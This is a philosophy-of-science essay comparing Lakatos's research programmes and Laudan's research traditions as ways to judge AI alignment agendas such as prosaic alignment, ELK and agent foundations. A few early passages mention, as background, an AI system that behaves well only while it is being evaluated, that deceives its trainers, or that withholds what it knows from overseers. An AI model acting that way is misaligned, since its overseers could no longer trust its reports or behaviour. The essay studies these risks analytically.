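# Research programmes and research traditions as units for appraising AI alignment agendas

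## Agendas, theories and units of appraisal

Research programmes and research traditions are two units that philosophers of science use to judge whether a line of research is making progress. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) defined a research programme as a series of theories that share a fixed set of central claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) presents the idea as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of telling science from non-science. In a research tradition, a unit proposed by the American philosopher Larry Laudan, even the deepest assumptions can change over time. The choice of unit matters for AI alignment, a young field whose researchers organise much of their work into agendas, each with a stated aim, some assumptions about AI systems and a preferred method.

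Research groups sometimes change several of an agenda's assumptions within a few years of publishing it but keep the name, and sometimes keep the assumptions but change the name. In the first case, anyone deciding whether to fund or join the work has to ask whether the agenda has progressed, or whether it failed and was replaced by another under the same name. If there is one agenda, its early failures and late successes should be judged together, but if there are two, one failed and the other has barely begun.

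*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an index of current work, says that researchers have no common knowledge of which agendas people have abandoned, why they abandoned them, or which they have only renamed. A commenter on its successor, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, maintains that one agenda is alive elsewhere in the community although its flagship project and the team behind it are gone. Whether the commenter is right depends on what the agenda consisted of.

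### The alignment problem and three agendas

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case, under attack, or in conditions unlike those of training. AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also covers organisations and regulation. Most machine learning research shows that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something. A score of 99.9% therefore gives little assurance if the other 0.1% includes a catastrophe. Researchers cannot test a system until it fails when the failure might be irreversible, and a capable system might behave well only because it is being evaluated.

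Three agendas recur below. The first, prosaic alignment, is the attempt to align advanced AI on the assumption that developers will build it with techniques much like today's, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Its best-known method is to train systems on human judgements of their behaviour. The researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic alignment" in 2016.

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is how to get an AI system to report information it has when its overseers cannot check that information themselves. For example, a system guarding a vault might predict that a thief will fool the camera, but report only what the camera will show.

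Agent foundations is mathematical work on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and hold goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, set it out as an agenda in 2014. The agenda's proponents expected that engineers would need a theory of such agents before they could make a very capable system reliably safe.

Even the borders between these agendas are open to dispute. One description of the field in the terms of the historian Thomas Kuhn classifies ELK as one of several proposals within prosaic alignment. By that classification, there are two agendas here, and if ELK failed, prosaic alignment would suffer a setback but continue.

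### Why a single result is too small a unit

A unit of appraisal is the thing whose progress one judges, such as an experiment, a theory, a long series of theories or a whole field. A single result is a poor measure of a line of research, although it looks like the most rigorous choice because one can at least check it.

The standard example is Uranus, which astronomers found straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, apparent evidence against the theory. They kept the laws of motion and gravitation, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and then found that planet, Neptune. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) retells the episode as a textbook case of progress in Lakatos's sense. Anyone who had judged Newton's theory on the orbit alone would have marked it down shortly before one of its great successes. Bad results can still matter, since astronomers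 later tried the same move for Mercury and looked for a planet that did not exist, but nobody can tell which kind of bad result they have when it first comes in. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) summarises Lakatos as concluding that a failed test is not by itself sufficient reason to give up, least of all when there is no alternative in sight.

Good results can also mislead. The post-mortem *The Field of AI Alignment* imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, and produces toy but tangible outputs. Bob is ahead if only results count. According to the post, however, he has made no progress on a problem that is likely to be a bottleneck,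 and it expects him to continue anyway. This assessment depends on a prior view of where the bottlenecks are, and a reader who thinks debate addresses one of them will judge Bob differently. But either reader has to assess the line of work that Bob's outputs belong to, as well as the outputs themselves.

Alignment adds a further difficulty because hardly anyone seems to check individual results. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to break the system) of its central claim. The study is very small and had only one coder, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. Still, the result would be unlikely if independent checking were routine in the field.

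For some purposes the single claim remains the right unit. A company about to release a system needs to know whether its claim of safety survives severe tests, and Navaie, following Popper, recommends such tests. They do not settle whether an agenda deserves another five years of work. Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, writes that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress. He notes that Copernicus's heliocentric astronomy at first predicted observations less well than the Ptolemaic system it eventually displaced. His two judgements are consistent because one concerns individual proposals and the other concerns the field, which can learn something from each proposal even if all of them fail.

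### Kuhn's paradigm and the "pre-paradigmatic" field

The larger unit that alignment researchers use most often is the paradigm, which Kuhn described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In the broad sense, a paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. Dotan and Milli (2020) point out in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that in the narrowest sense it is an exemplar, one widely accepted solution to a problem. In Kuhn's account, the members of a field agree on little before they have a paradigm. Once they have one, they do "normal science", using its tools to solve puzzles. As puzzles that resist solution pile up, confidence breaks down in a crisis, and the community eventually moves to a new paradigm.

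Alignment researchers often say that their field is "pre-paradigmatic". *Disagreements about alignment* takes the phrase to suggest that alignment will one day have a clear paradigm. It proposes that researchers work towards agreement on foundations by stating the assumptions behind their frameworks, criticising one another's assumptions and holding conferences on them. In *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* a researcher is asked how many paradigms separate the field from the right one and guesses "maybe 3".

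The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks that this talk misreads Kuhn. He takes a paradigm to be a proven approach to solving problems, which wins by solving a few that people outside the approach already consider urgent. Researchers do not merge their frames into a paradigm by explaining them to one another at length. He therefore thinks that a researcher in a pre-paradigmatic field should find out which problems rival camps consider important and solve some of them with her own tools. Explanation is useful mainly for learning what those problems are.

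Kwa's reading is close to Kuhn's exemplar, and it has the practical merit that people can act on it immediately. But it requires problems that the camps agree are important. The quarrel over Bob's work suggests that there may be few of these, and without them, even a strong solution will persuade only people who already agreed.

Another difficulty is that researchers disagree about whether mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, has a paradigm. Lee Sharkey, who works in the field, argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it has always had one, inherited from computational neuroscience. The inheritance includes the idea that networks represent things across many neurons, the practice of removing a part to see what breaks, and the habit of counting a neuron with a recognisable meaning as a finding. Sharkey sees two "waves"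 within that paradigm. The first failed when researchers discovered that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. The second began with a method for separating these mixtures, and he believes it is now in a crisis of its own. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes the opposite view, arguing that the field's popular techniques would fail to explain even a microprocessor, which people understand completely.

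Sharkey concedes that whether interpretability has a paradigm depends largely on its parent field. It has one if it is treated as a branch of neuroscience, but one could very reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic if it is treated as a branch of machine learning. The facts about the research are the same in both cases, so the choice of unit largely determines the verdict.

The paradigm is an awkward unit for comparing agendas because it belongs to a whole community, and Kuhn thought a mature science mostly has one at a time. Alignment has several agendas at once, and the same people often move between them. Lakatos and Laudan both expected rivals to coexist for long periods, so their units are more natural ones to try.

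### Can a plan have a core?

Before using research programmes or traditions to appraise alignment agendas, we need to answer the objection that an agenda may contain nothing that could serve as a hard core, in which case the comparison may rest only on similar wording. In Lakatos's account, a programme's hard core is the set of claims that its members decide not to give up, and his favourite example is Newton's laws. Those laws are true or false, whereas an alignment agenda is a plan for getting something done, and plans are neither true nor false.

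Dotan and Milli ran into this problem with machine learning itself. They study model-types, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, and argue that a commitment to one of these organises research much as a paradigm or a programme does:

- It selects problems. Researchers committed to neural networks work on what networks do badly, such as causal or logical reasoning.
- It narrows the search for solutions, since they adjust the network before they consider another kind of model.
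- It changes the resources of the whole discipline, because they build the chips, software and datasets that networks need.

When a neural network fails, its defenders can blame too little data or computing power, just as a Newtonian can blame the instruments for a failed prediction. But Dotan and Milli acknowledge that a model-type is not a theory and does not straightforwardly consist of hypotheses. They conclude that a discipline may do what paradigms and programmes do without much theorising, and they leave open how far those older concepts apply.

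That is a useful precedent, and alignment agendas are an easier case than model-types because a plan to align AI systems assumes a lot about what those systems will be like. One recent survey of the field lists assumptions behind "iterative alignment", the practice of repeatedly nudging a model towards better outputs. They include that language models might scale up to general intelligence, that progress is generally smooth, and that it will be hard for a model to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Any of these could turn out to be false, which would weaken the plan.

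So the reply is to look for an agenda's core in the commitments it requires of its members. These core commitments, whether or not they are fixed, are of three kinds.

- Aim: what the work is supposed to achieve. ELK aims at an AI system that reports what it knows.
- World: what the agenda takes to be true of AI systems and their development. Prosaic alignment takes it that advanced AI could come from techniques like the present ones.
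- Method: how to go about the work. Agent foundations proceeds by building mathematical models of idealised agents.

Commitments about the world, methods and aims can fail in different ways. Evidence can refute a commitment. A method can produce nothing useful for years without being false. An aim can turn out to be impossible or no longer worth pursuing.

Aim alone is not enough to tell agendas apart. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety so that a project belongs to the field if and only if it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. This definition may help to draw the boundary of the field, but all three agendas meet it, and so would almost anything that one of them might turn into. An agenda identified only by that aim would therefore almost never count as having ended.

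Some commitments are hard to sort. ELK's aim, for example, assumes that a system can know things it does not report, which is itself a claim about the world. Appraisers will sometimes have to argue about where a commitment belongs, and they should do so openly.

The success of a neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, a test of image recognition, helped turn researchers towards deep learning. According to Dotan and Milli, it also led them to judge models in settings where data and computing power are plentiful, which are the conditions that suit deep learning best. Commitment to an approach can therefore change the standards used to judge it, and this applies to alignment agendas too. Someone who shares the aim of agent foundations will count confusions about agency as the problems that matter, and will think little of a method that only makes today's chatbots better behaved.

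Shimi doubts the enterprise more fundamentally, complaining that Popper, Kuhn and even the self-declared anarchist Paul Feyerabend wanted a few simple rules for all of science and treated physics as representative of the rest. His example is physicists' habit of guessing that an unknown function will be a simple one, such as a constant or an exponential. The guess usually works in physics, but it should not be expected to work for the functions behind advanced machine learning or social life. On this view, each field needs strategies suited to its own circumstances.

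This is a reason not to judge alignment research by a standard of success taken from the history of astronomy, especially because alignment researchers must supply evidence that something will not happen. It is a much weaker reason not to ask what a group has kept constant while changing everything else, since one can ask this about any line of work without assuming that the answer follows a law. Shimi himself appeals to Copernicus when he defends alignment research, so he does not object to all historical comparison.

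### Earlier applications to AI

Most of the existing work uses Kuhn. Apart from Sharkey, at least one book chapter treats AI safety as an emerging paradigm. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 presents Sharkey's analysis as a model and says the rest of AI research is equally ready for such study. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) uses "paradigm" more loosely, for kinds of AI system and technique such as reinforcement learning, and examines which safety problems researchers have studied under each paradigm.

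Lakatos appears less often. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) applies his unit of appraisal, the research programme, to the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. It argues for judging that work by its record over time rather than as a single falsifiable hypothesis. The paper is about cognitive science, not alignment.

A 2026 forum post argues that the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the mark of a degenerating programme, Lakatos's term for one that only explains away its failures. The post traces several shifts in the definition, starting from human-level ability in every area, with the Turing test as the benchmark. By the end, some writers define AGI so that existing systems already qualify. The author considers one early shift, to graded levels of capability, legitimate because it yielded a measurable prediction, but regards the later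 ones as retreats.

The argument is suggestive, but its unit of appraisal is questionable. The definitions come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, an investment firm and a group of academics writing in *Nature*, and it is not obvious that these groups ever belonged to one programme or agreed to defend one core. If they did not, the changes between definitions are disagreements between separate groups, and Lakatos's charge of degeneration does not apply. To support the charge, one would need a group whose commitments can be followed from year to year, as they can be in the three alignment agendas.

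Laudan's ideas have hardly been applied to AI. The only sustained application found is You On AI's *Larry Laudan — On AI*, a machine-written book that describes itself as a "simulation of thought" by a language model. It concerns the public debate about AI, which the companion You On AI Field Guide's *The Problem-Solving Model of Progress* sorts into "triumphalist" and "elegist" traditions. Neither work is scholarship on Laudan or discusses an alignment agenda. There is therefore no established view on whether prosaic alignment, ELK or agent foundations is a research tradition in Laudan's sense, and anyone who classifies them has to argue from what their proponents wrote and did.

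## Lakatos's research programme and its fixed hard core

A failed prediction does not by itself show which assumption was wrong. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a radio star whose satellites stray from the paths predicted by the best theory of gravitation. Astronomers know where the satellites are only through a theory of radio-optics, so the observations show only that the two theories are inconsistent, and astronomers could blame either one. Lakatos therefore distinguishes refuting a theory from rejecting it. Kepler's elliptical orbits may have refuted Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets round the sun, but only Newton's theory led astronomers to reject it.

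Lakatos's 1970 essay, the first chapter of *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), is his fullest account of which assumptions researchers should blame when a prediction fails.

### The parts of a programme

The hard core of the Newtonian programme is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The negative heuristic is the rule that researchers must not conclude that any of these laws is false when a prediction fails. They must instead look for the fault in the protective belt, which is everything else that goes into a prediction, such as the number and masses of the planets, their starting positions and the theories behind the instruments.

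Lakatos illustrates the rule with an invented story. A small planet strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian physicist supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on it, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope large enough to see the unknown planet. They find nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, but a satellite sent to look for the dust finds none. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. He never considers giving up the law of gravitation, although Newtonians would have celebrated the discovery of the planet, the cloud or the field as a victory for it.

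Scientists can also revise observations that conflict with a theory. In 1694, while working on the motion of the moon, Newton visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, some of whose data contradicted Newton's theory. Newton told him how to reinterpret the data. Flamsteed went back to his observations and wrote a month later that one figure could be reduced by about 20 seconds of arc if Newton's assumption about the earth was right.

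The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out set of hints about how to build the belt, and in what order. Newton began with a point-like planet and a fixed, point-like sun, and used this model to derive the inverse-square law for Kepler's ellipse. His third law ruled the model out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. Next he added more planets but left out the forces between them. He then replaced the points with balls, since a massive point would be infinitely dense, and the mathematics of this step delayed his *Principia* by more than a decade. He went on to let the balls spin and wobble, and then added the forces between the planets. According to Lakatos, Newton started to look anxiously at the facts only at this stage, and then moved on to bulging planets.

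Newton knew that his early models were false, so an astronomer who refuted one would have taught him nothing. The same is true of researchers in any field who begin with toy models they expect to replace. Critics gain little by pointing out that these models are unrealistic, but they can fairly ask whether the researchers have a plan for the next model.

Lakatos thinks one can also express a positive heuristic as a general picture of the world. Newton's picture was that planets are roughly spherical, gravitating spinning tops. This picture is more flexible than the hard core. When a programme is in trouble, researchers can continue it by revising the picture, a revision Lakatos calls a "creative shift".

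### Progress and degeneration

The exact definitions apply to a series of theories, T1, T2, T3 and so on. Each theory comes from the one before by adding assumptions, or by reinterpreting terms, in order to deal with an observation that does not fit. Each must also have at least as much content as the part of its predecessor that has survived testing. Lakatos then defines three kinds of shift:

- A shift is theoretically progressive if each new theory has more empirical content than its predecessor. This means that it predicts some novel fact, one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even impossible.
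- A shift is empirically progressive if, in addition, tests bear out some of this extra content, so that each new theory leads to the discovery of a new fact.
- A shift is progressive if it is both theoretically and empirically progressive, and degenerating if it is not.

By these definitions, a series of theories is degenerating if none of its bold predictions comes true, although Lakatos would still count it as scientific. In the story of the missing planet, each new guess predicts something new, so the series is theoretically progressive, but nobody finds anything. Later in the essay, Lakatos supposes that the predictions are eventually verified, which makes the same series a success.

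Lakatos relaxes the standard for a whole programme. Every step must still add content, but confirmation is only needed "every now and then". He needs this concession to fit the history, in which even good programmes go through long stretches without confirmation. But it makes the standard much harder to apply to a programme that is still running.

Novel predictions carry so much weight because anyone can patch a theory to fit facts already known. Edmond Halley, working within Newton's programme, calculated a comet's orbit from a short stretch of its path and predicted its return. It came back in 1758, after both Halley and Newton had died. The popular view in Newton's day was that comets were warnings from an angry God, and Kepler had thought they moved in straight lines, so neither view gave any reason to expect the comet to return.

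The order of events therefore matters. The followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while the followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the earth at rest, adjusted their system to fit the phases afterwards. Lakatos gives credit only to the Copernicans. He accepts that the same theories and evidence could form a progressive series in one order and a degenerating one in another. Kuhn disagreed and called the prediction about Venus propaganda rather than proof. Lakatos's rule seems a sensible protection against patching theories after the fact, but dates alone do not always settle what is novel. Johann Balmer published a formula for some of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum in 1885, and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom implied that formula in 1913. Lakatos argues that Bohr still predicted something new, that differences between energy levels inside the atom obey the formula. Physicists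 could accept this as a new fact only after they had come to trust Bohr's theory on other grounds.

A researcher could add an unrelated but true guess to a theory and claim the new prediction as progress. Lakatos rules this out by requiring that additions belong to the positive heuristic. Otherwise, he calls the additions ad hoc and the programme degenerating, even when the predictions succeed.

### Why the core is fixed

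The core is fixed because researchers decide to fix it. Lakatos took this idea from Henri Poincaré and other philosophers, who argued that Newton's mechanics lasted so long because scientists decided, after considerable early success, to stop letting experiments refute it. Such a decision is useful because people who abandon an idea at the first failure never learn what it could have done. But Lakatos considers it rational only while changes to the protective belt keep producing confirmed predictions. If the programme stops anticipating novel facts, the core may "crumble".

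The hard core also determines which theories belong to the same programme. Newton's model of a planet as a point and his model of a bulging planet belong to one series because both use the same four laws. If the models had nothing in common, there would be no reason to count their successes and failures together.

A changed core therefore means a new programme. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, equates abandoning the core with abandoning the programme, and Lakatos describes rejecting a programme as eliminating its hard core together with its plan for building protective belts. So a research group that gives up a core commitment and carries on under the old name has started a second programme, which cannot simply inherit the first one's record. On Lakatos's rules, the second programme supersedes the first only if it explains what the first got right and also successfully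 predicts something new. Laudan objected that the deepest assumptions of real scientific schools do change while the schools continue.

These two grounds for fixity are open to different kinds of criticism. The claim that researchers decide to protect a core is about their behaviour, so historical evidence can refute it. The claim that a shared core makes a series of theories one programme is a rule for counting programmes. Evidence about researchers' intentions cannot refute that rule, but we can criticise it if it gives implausible counts.

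### How cores form and stretch

Lakatos qualifies the idea of a fixed hard core in a footnote. He writes that a hard core develops slowly, through a long preliminary process of trial and error, rather than emerging fully armed like Athena from the head of Zeus. He says he does not discuss this process in the essay.

In a young field, the founders of an agenda may revise one of its basic assumptions after three years. This could mean that one programme has ended and another has begun, or that no hard core had formed yet. Lakatos gives no test for telling these cases apart. Given his definitions, a reasonable test is whether people had already been protecting the assumption by blaming something else when results went against it. If they had, a core had already formed. A statement of the assumption in a founding document is weaker evidence, because people may never have defended it against contrary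 results.

The meaning of an established core can also change. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure chemical elements are whole numbers, on a scale where hydrogen is 1. Chlorine came out at about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving the methods of purification. Their partial success encouraged some chemists but did not satisfy others, and the Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up on the idea in 1860. Ernest Rutherford's school recognised only after 1910 that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still be separable by physical means. This explained the result for chlorine, because what chemists had called pure chlorine was a mixture of such elements.

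Later scientists kept Prout's claim about pure elements but changed what "pure element" meant. Lakatos calls this a "concept-stretching expansion" of the programme and treats the whole century of work as one programme. A stricter reader could say that the core changed and that, by Lakatos's own rule, a new programme began. His verdict is understandable, since the new meaning vindicated the people who had kept defending the claim. But it shows that he was willing to let a core's meaning change when the result was good, which comes close to saving a core by redescribing it more abstractly.

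### Grafted programmes and the size of the unit

Bohr's work on the atom raises a different difficulty, because its core contradicted physics that Bohr and his colleagues continued to use. In Rutherford's model, electrons circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, due to James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz, such an atom should collapse. Bohr set the contradiction aside and adopted five postulates, which Lakatos identifies as the hard core of his programme. In outline, they are:

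1. An atom radiates energy only when it passes between certain "stationary" states.
2. Ordinary mechanics governs the stationary states but not the passage between them.
3. The radiation has a single frequency ν, fixed by the energy E through E = hν, where h is Planck's constant.
4. In a stationary state with a circular orbit, the electron's angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π.
5. In the atom's permanent state, the angular momentum of every electron is exactly h/2π.

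Lakatos says that Bohr "grafted" his programme onto Maxwell's, as the Copernicans had grafted their astronomy onto Aristotle's physics. Bohr's first model, with a fixed nucleus and a circular orbit, predicted unknown series of lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and physicists found one in 1914, another in 1922 and a third in 1924. The model also seemed to fail, because Alfred Fowler had produced a series that it did not allow for. Bohr replied that the lines came from ionised helium and correctly predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine. Fowler then objected that the wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr answered that the nucleus moves as well, so the calculation should replace the electron's mass m with m/(1 + m/M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Fowler conceded the point. These changes were to the protective belt and left the five postulates as they were.

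By the early 1920s the programme was in decline. One of its formulas for the spectra of molecules failed, and Bohr's followers replaced a term in it only because the new term fitted. Wave mechanics, which began with a paper by Louis de Broglie in 1924, explained Bohr's quantum conditions, predicted new facts and replaced the programme.

Grafting shows that researchers can rely on assumptions that contradict their programme's hard core without changing that core. Lakatos thinks it is rational to exploit such a programme while it is producing results, as long as researchers treat the contradiction as a problem still to be solved. He criticises Planck, who spent years trying to reconcile the quantum with classical physics, and the followers of Bohr who came to regard inconsistency as a feature of nature.

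The case also exposes a gap in the rule that a changed core means a new programme. The rule applies once the core is settled, but it doesn't specify how large a body of work to look for a core in. Lakatos writes about Bohr's programme, which wave mechanics replaced, but also about the research programme of quantum theory as a whole, and he even says that all of science can be regarded as a single huge programme. Bohr's programme ended in the mid-1920s, while quantum theory gave up some of its postulates and went on to its greatest successes, so whether the programme survived depends on which of the two is being appraised. The disagreement over whether ELK is an agenda of its own or a part of prosaic alignment is likewise about which unit to appraise.

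### Newtonians who doubted the law of gravitation

Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who had edited a volume with Lakatos, challenged the fixed core most directly. According to Leslie Allan's *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal* (2016), Musgrave argued in 1976 that Newtonians did not all treat the core as irrefutable, since some proposed changing the mathematical form of the law of gravitation to make it fit observations. In 1747, for example, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut suggested adding a small term to the law because his calculations gave only about half the observed rotation of the moon's orbit. He withdrew the suggestion two years later, when a more careful calculation removed the discrepancy.

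Allan accepts the objection and explains the law's survival differently. Newtonians could understand an inverse-square law geometrically. Light from a source spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, so its intensity falls in the same proportion, and they thought of gravity similarly. Electric and magnetic forces later turned out to follow the same pattern. A law with an extra term would have fitted the moon's motion but made gravity wholly mysterious. On this explanation, the core was very well entrenched but not immune to revision, because the Newtonians' reasons for keeping it could be outweighed.

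Lakatos died in 1974, so any reply has to come from what he had already written. The best one starts from his remark that "the Proutian programme is not Prout's programme". Prout never set out the programme that bears his name. For Lakatos, a programme is a historian's reconstruction, made with hindsight, of how the ideas developed, and what individuals believed about their own work is a separate subject. A Lakatosian can therefore grant that Clairaut wavered, and say that he briefly left the Newtonian programme when he proposed a new law and returned when a better calculation accounted for the moon's motion. The programme recommends this kind of repair, which keeps the law unchanged. The astronomers who found Neptune also kept the law.

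This reply preserves the rule for counting programmes and fits Clairaut's case well. But the historian now fixes the core, so the claim that researchers fix it by their own decision has to be dropped. Allan, following Feyerabend, warns that without reasonably clear rules for reconstructing a core, historians can select whatever material suits them, and Allan admits that he has no such rules. The danger is greater for an agenda that is still under way, because nobody yet has the hindsight the reply depends on. Musgrave's objection therefore succeeds against the idea that scientists treat their core as untouchable, but it leaves open whether changing the core creates a new programme.

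### Why there is no date for giving up

Lakatos denies that researchers should drop a programme once it degenerates. The only objective reason he recognises for eliminating a programme is a rival that explains its successes and shows greater power to anticipate new facts. Even then, the losing programme may recover. Prout's idea took about a century to succeed. The kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades until the theory of Brownian motion put it ahead in 1905. A deadline would have stopped both. Lakatos concludes that there is no "instant rationality", and that people can judge programmes wisely only in hindsight.

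Feyerabend replied that such standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. A degenerating shift may turn out to be the start of a much longer period of advance, so a researcher urged to stop can always answer, "why not wait a bit longer?" (Feyerabend, quoted in Branahl). Without a limit, Feyerabend thought, Lakatos's standards were merely verbal ornaments. *String Theory and General Methodology* similarly but more mildly concludes that Lakatos's theory needs improvement, because its prescriptions allow one to defend either persisting or giving up as rational.

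Lakatos answers that Feyerabend confuses appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He thinks people can rationally take the risk of staying with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they don't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He also thinks the records of rival programmes should always be public.

This is a good answer for individual researchers. But in the same passage Lakatos adds that journal editors should refuse papers that merely reassert a degenerating programme or patch it up, and that research foundations should refuse it money. A foundation has to decide this year, so Feyerabend's question about time applies again if the appraisal is to guide its decision. Lakatos leaves such decisions to common sense, guided by his criteria, but the missing time limit remains a real weakness for a funder.

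### Programmes that stagnate

Branahl argues that part of the trouble lies in having only two verdicts. A programme may go for decades without a confirmed prediction because nobody can afford, or knows how to build, the necessary experiment. "Progressive" is then plainly wrong, but "degenerating" blames the researchers for something outside their control. Lakatos did use the word "stagnating", but as another name for degeneration. Branahl proposes it as a neutral third verdict, with fundamental physics as the main example, and sets four conditions:

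- Members of the programme themselves regard the lack of empirical progress as a problem, and no longer think that "now and then" describes it.
- No rival programme is making progress on the same ground.
- The obstacle is a benign one, such as the limits of present technology, money or perhaps human intelligence. False predictions, faulty methods and badly posed problems do not qualify.
- The work is too valuable to abandon, as shown by such signs as its importance to the discipline, continued funding and many young researchers.

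Lakatos asks only whether a programme's confirmations have stopped, and the proposal's main contribution is to make an appraiser ask why. It also gives researchers a respectable reason to keep their hard core while they wait.

It does less to answer Feyerabend. Branahl holds that each discipline has its own rough sense of how long is too long, and suggests the remaining lifetime of a theory's founders as a cautious estimate. But Branahl concedes that setting a limit in advance can amount to demanding that scientists know the solution before they have found it. The condition about benign obstacles is also hard to apply from outside, since critics of a stalled programme usually say its problem is badly posed, and its members usually say the experiment is too difficult. Funding and recruits are weak evidence that a programme is progressing, because a degenerating one can have plenty of both.

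An alignment agenda about AI systems more capable than any yet built could plausibly claim that it faces a benign obstacle, at least until such systems exist. It would have more trouble meeting the condition about rivals, because Branahl would call it degenerating if another agenda progressed on the same problem while it waited.

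## Laudan's research tradition and its changeable core

Laudan agreed with Lakatos that people should appraise long-lived lines of research instead of single theories. But in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he replaced Lakatos's research programme with the research tradition, whose deepest assumptions can change while the tradition continues. He also measured progress by solving problems instead of predicting novel facts.

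### What a tradition contains

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, Laudan's research tradition is a set of broad assumptions about what a domain contains and how it works, and about how researchers should study its problems and construct theories. Laudan also called it a set of "ontological and methodological do's and don'ts" (quoted in Moser 1991, *Scientific Rationality and Progress*), where "ontological" means concerning what exists. Neither definition includes aims, but Laudan and colleagues (1986) add a set of cognitive aims in *Scientific Change*. Anyone applying the concept to alignment agendas needs this addition, because an agenda is a plan for achieving something.

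A research tradition is a family of theories. Each theory is a specific set of claims, such as Einstein's account of how light knocks electrons out of metal. Experiments can test a theory, but they cannot directly test the tradition it belongs to. A tradition succeeds if its theories solve the problems they face.

Gholson and Barker (1985), in *Kuhn, Lakatos, and Laudan*, illustrate the difference with the physics of light in the second quarter of the nineteenth century. All the theories of that time assumed that light was a wave in the aether, a material medium with the properties of an elastic solid. Physicists could therefore use the methods of Newtonian mechanics for solids. But to derive the laws of reflection and refraction, they had to decide how the aether inside a transparent object differed from the aether outside it. Some kept its density constant and let its elasticity vary, and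 others did the reverse. The two groups of theories contradicted each other but belonged to the same tradition. Gholson and Barker think that Lakatos's programme cannot accommodate such a case, because its theories follow one another in a single chain.

A tradition encourages researchers to build theories that fit its ontology, discourages theories that don't, and provides research methods. Laudan and colleagues add that it contains guidelines for modifying theories so that they solve more problems, and criteria for an adequate solution. But it does not determine which theories its members propose, so the physicists could disagree about the aether's density.

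### Why Laudan rejected a fixed core

Laudan's main reason for thinking that a tradition's core can change was historical. Aristotelian physics included the doctrine that motion in a void is impossible, and some Aristotelians later abandoned it. Newtonians at first required all matter to have inertial mass, the property by which a body resists acceleration, and some later dropped the requirement. Laudan saw no reason to say that either group had left its tradition. Similarly, eighteenth-century Newtonians could not reject absolute space and time, a fixed framework that exists independently of the things in it, but a century later physicists no longer treated it as untouchable.

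Laudan therefore replaced the fixed core with a changing one. At any given time, a tradition has some elements that its members cannot reject without leaving it, but the set of these elements changes. He expected the changes to be small. When a problem arises, researchers usually alter a specific theory, for example by revising a constant or refining a term. If that fails, they may suspect a deeper conceptual fault and look for the smallest change to the tradition's ontology or methods that would remove it.

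A defender of Lakatos could answer that the Newtonian examples leave the hard core intact. The four laws in Lakatos's hard core include neither absolute space nor the doctrine that all matter has inertial mass, so by his description, Newtonians who gave these up changed only the protective belt. One could reply that the core did change, because the laws of motion need some account of what it is to move, which absolute space had provided. But as the case of Clairaut showed, historians have no clear rule for settling what belongs in the core. The examples therefore refute a fixed core only if one already agrees that these doctrines were part of it.

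The line from Copernicus to Newton is a harder case for Lakatos. Gholson and Barker report that nobody has found one core principle that Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo and Newton all accepted. Yet statements by the four men and their successors indicate that the four were developing a single body of ideas. It is fairly easy to find principles that Copernicus shared with Kepler, Kepler with Galileo, or Newton with each of his predecessors. On Laudan's account, such overlaps are enough to hold a tradition together. A Lakatosian could instead count several programmes, but would have to explain where one ended and the next began, and why the participants thought they were continuing the same work.

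Gholson and Barker's other evidence comes from psychology, where experiments led researchers to replace core assumptions within about fifteen years. Around 1950, mathematical learning theory, part of the study of conditioning, assumed that learning is gradual and that cues in the environment come to control responses. In 1957 the psychologist Irvin Rock presented strong evidence that learning, at least in college students, happens all at once or not at all. William Estes, a leading figure in mathematical learning theory, ran his own experiments and had reached the same conclusion by 1960. In 1962 Frank Restle, another leading figure, restated the theory so that learners select and test hypotheses until one works.

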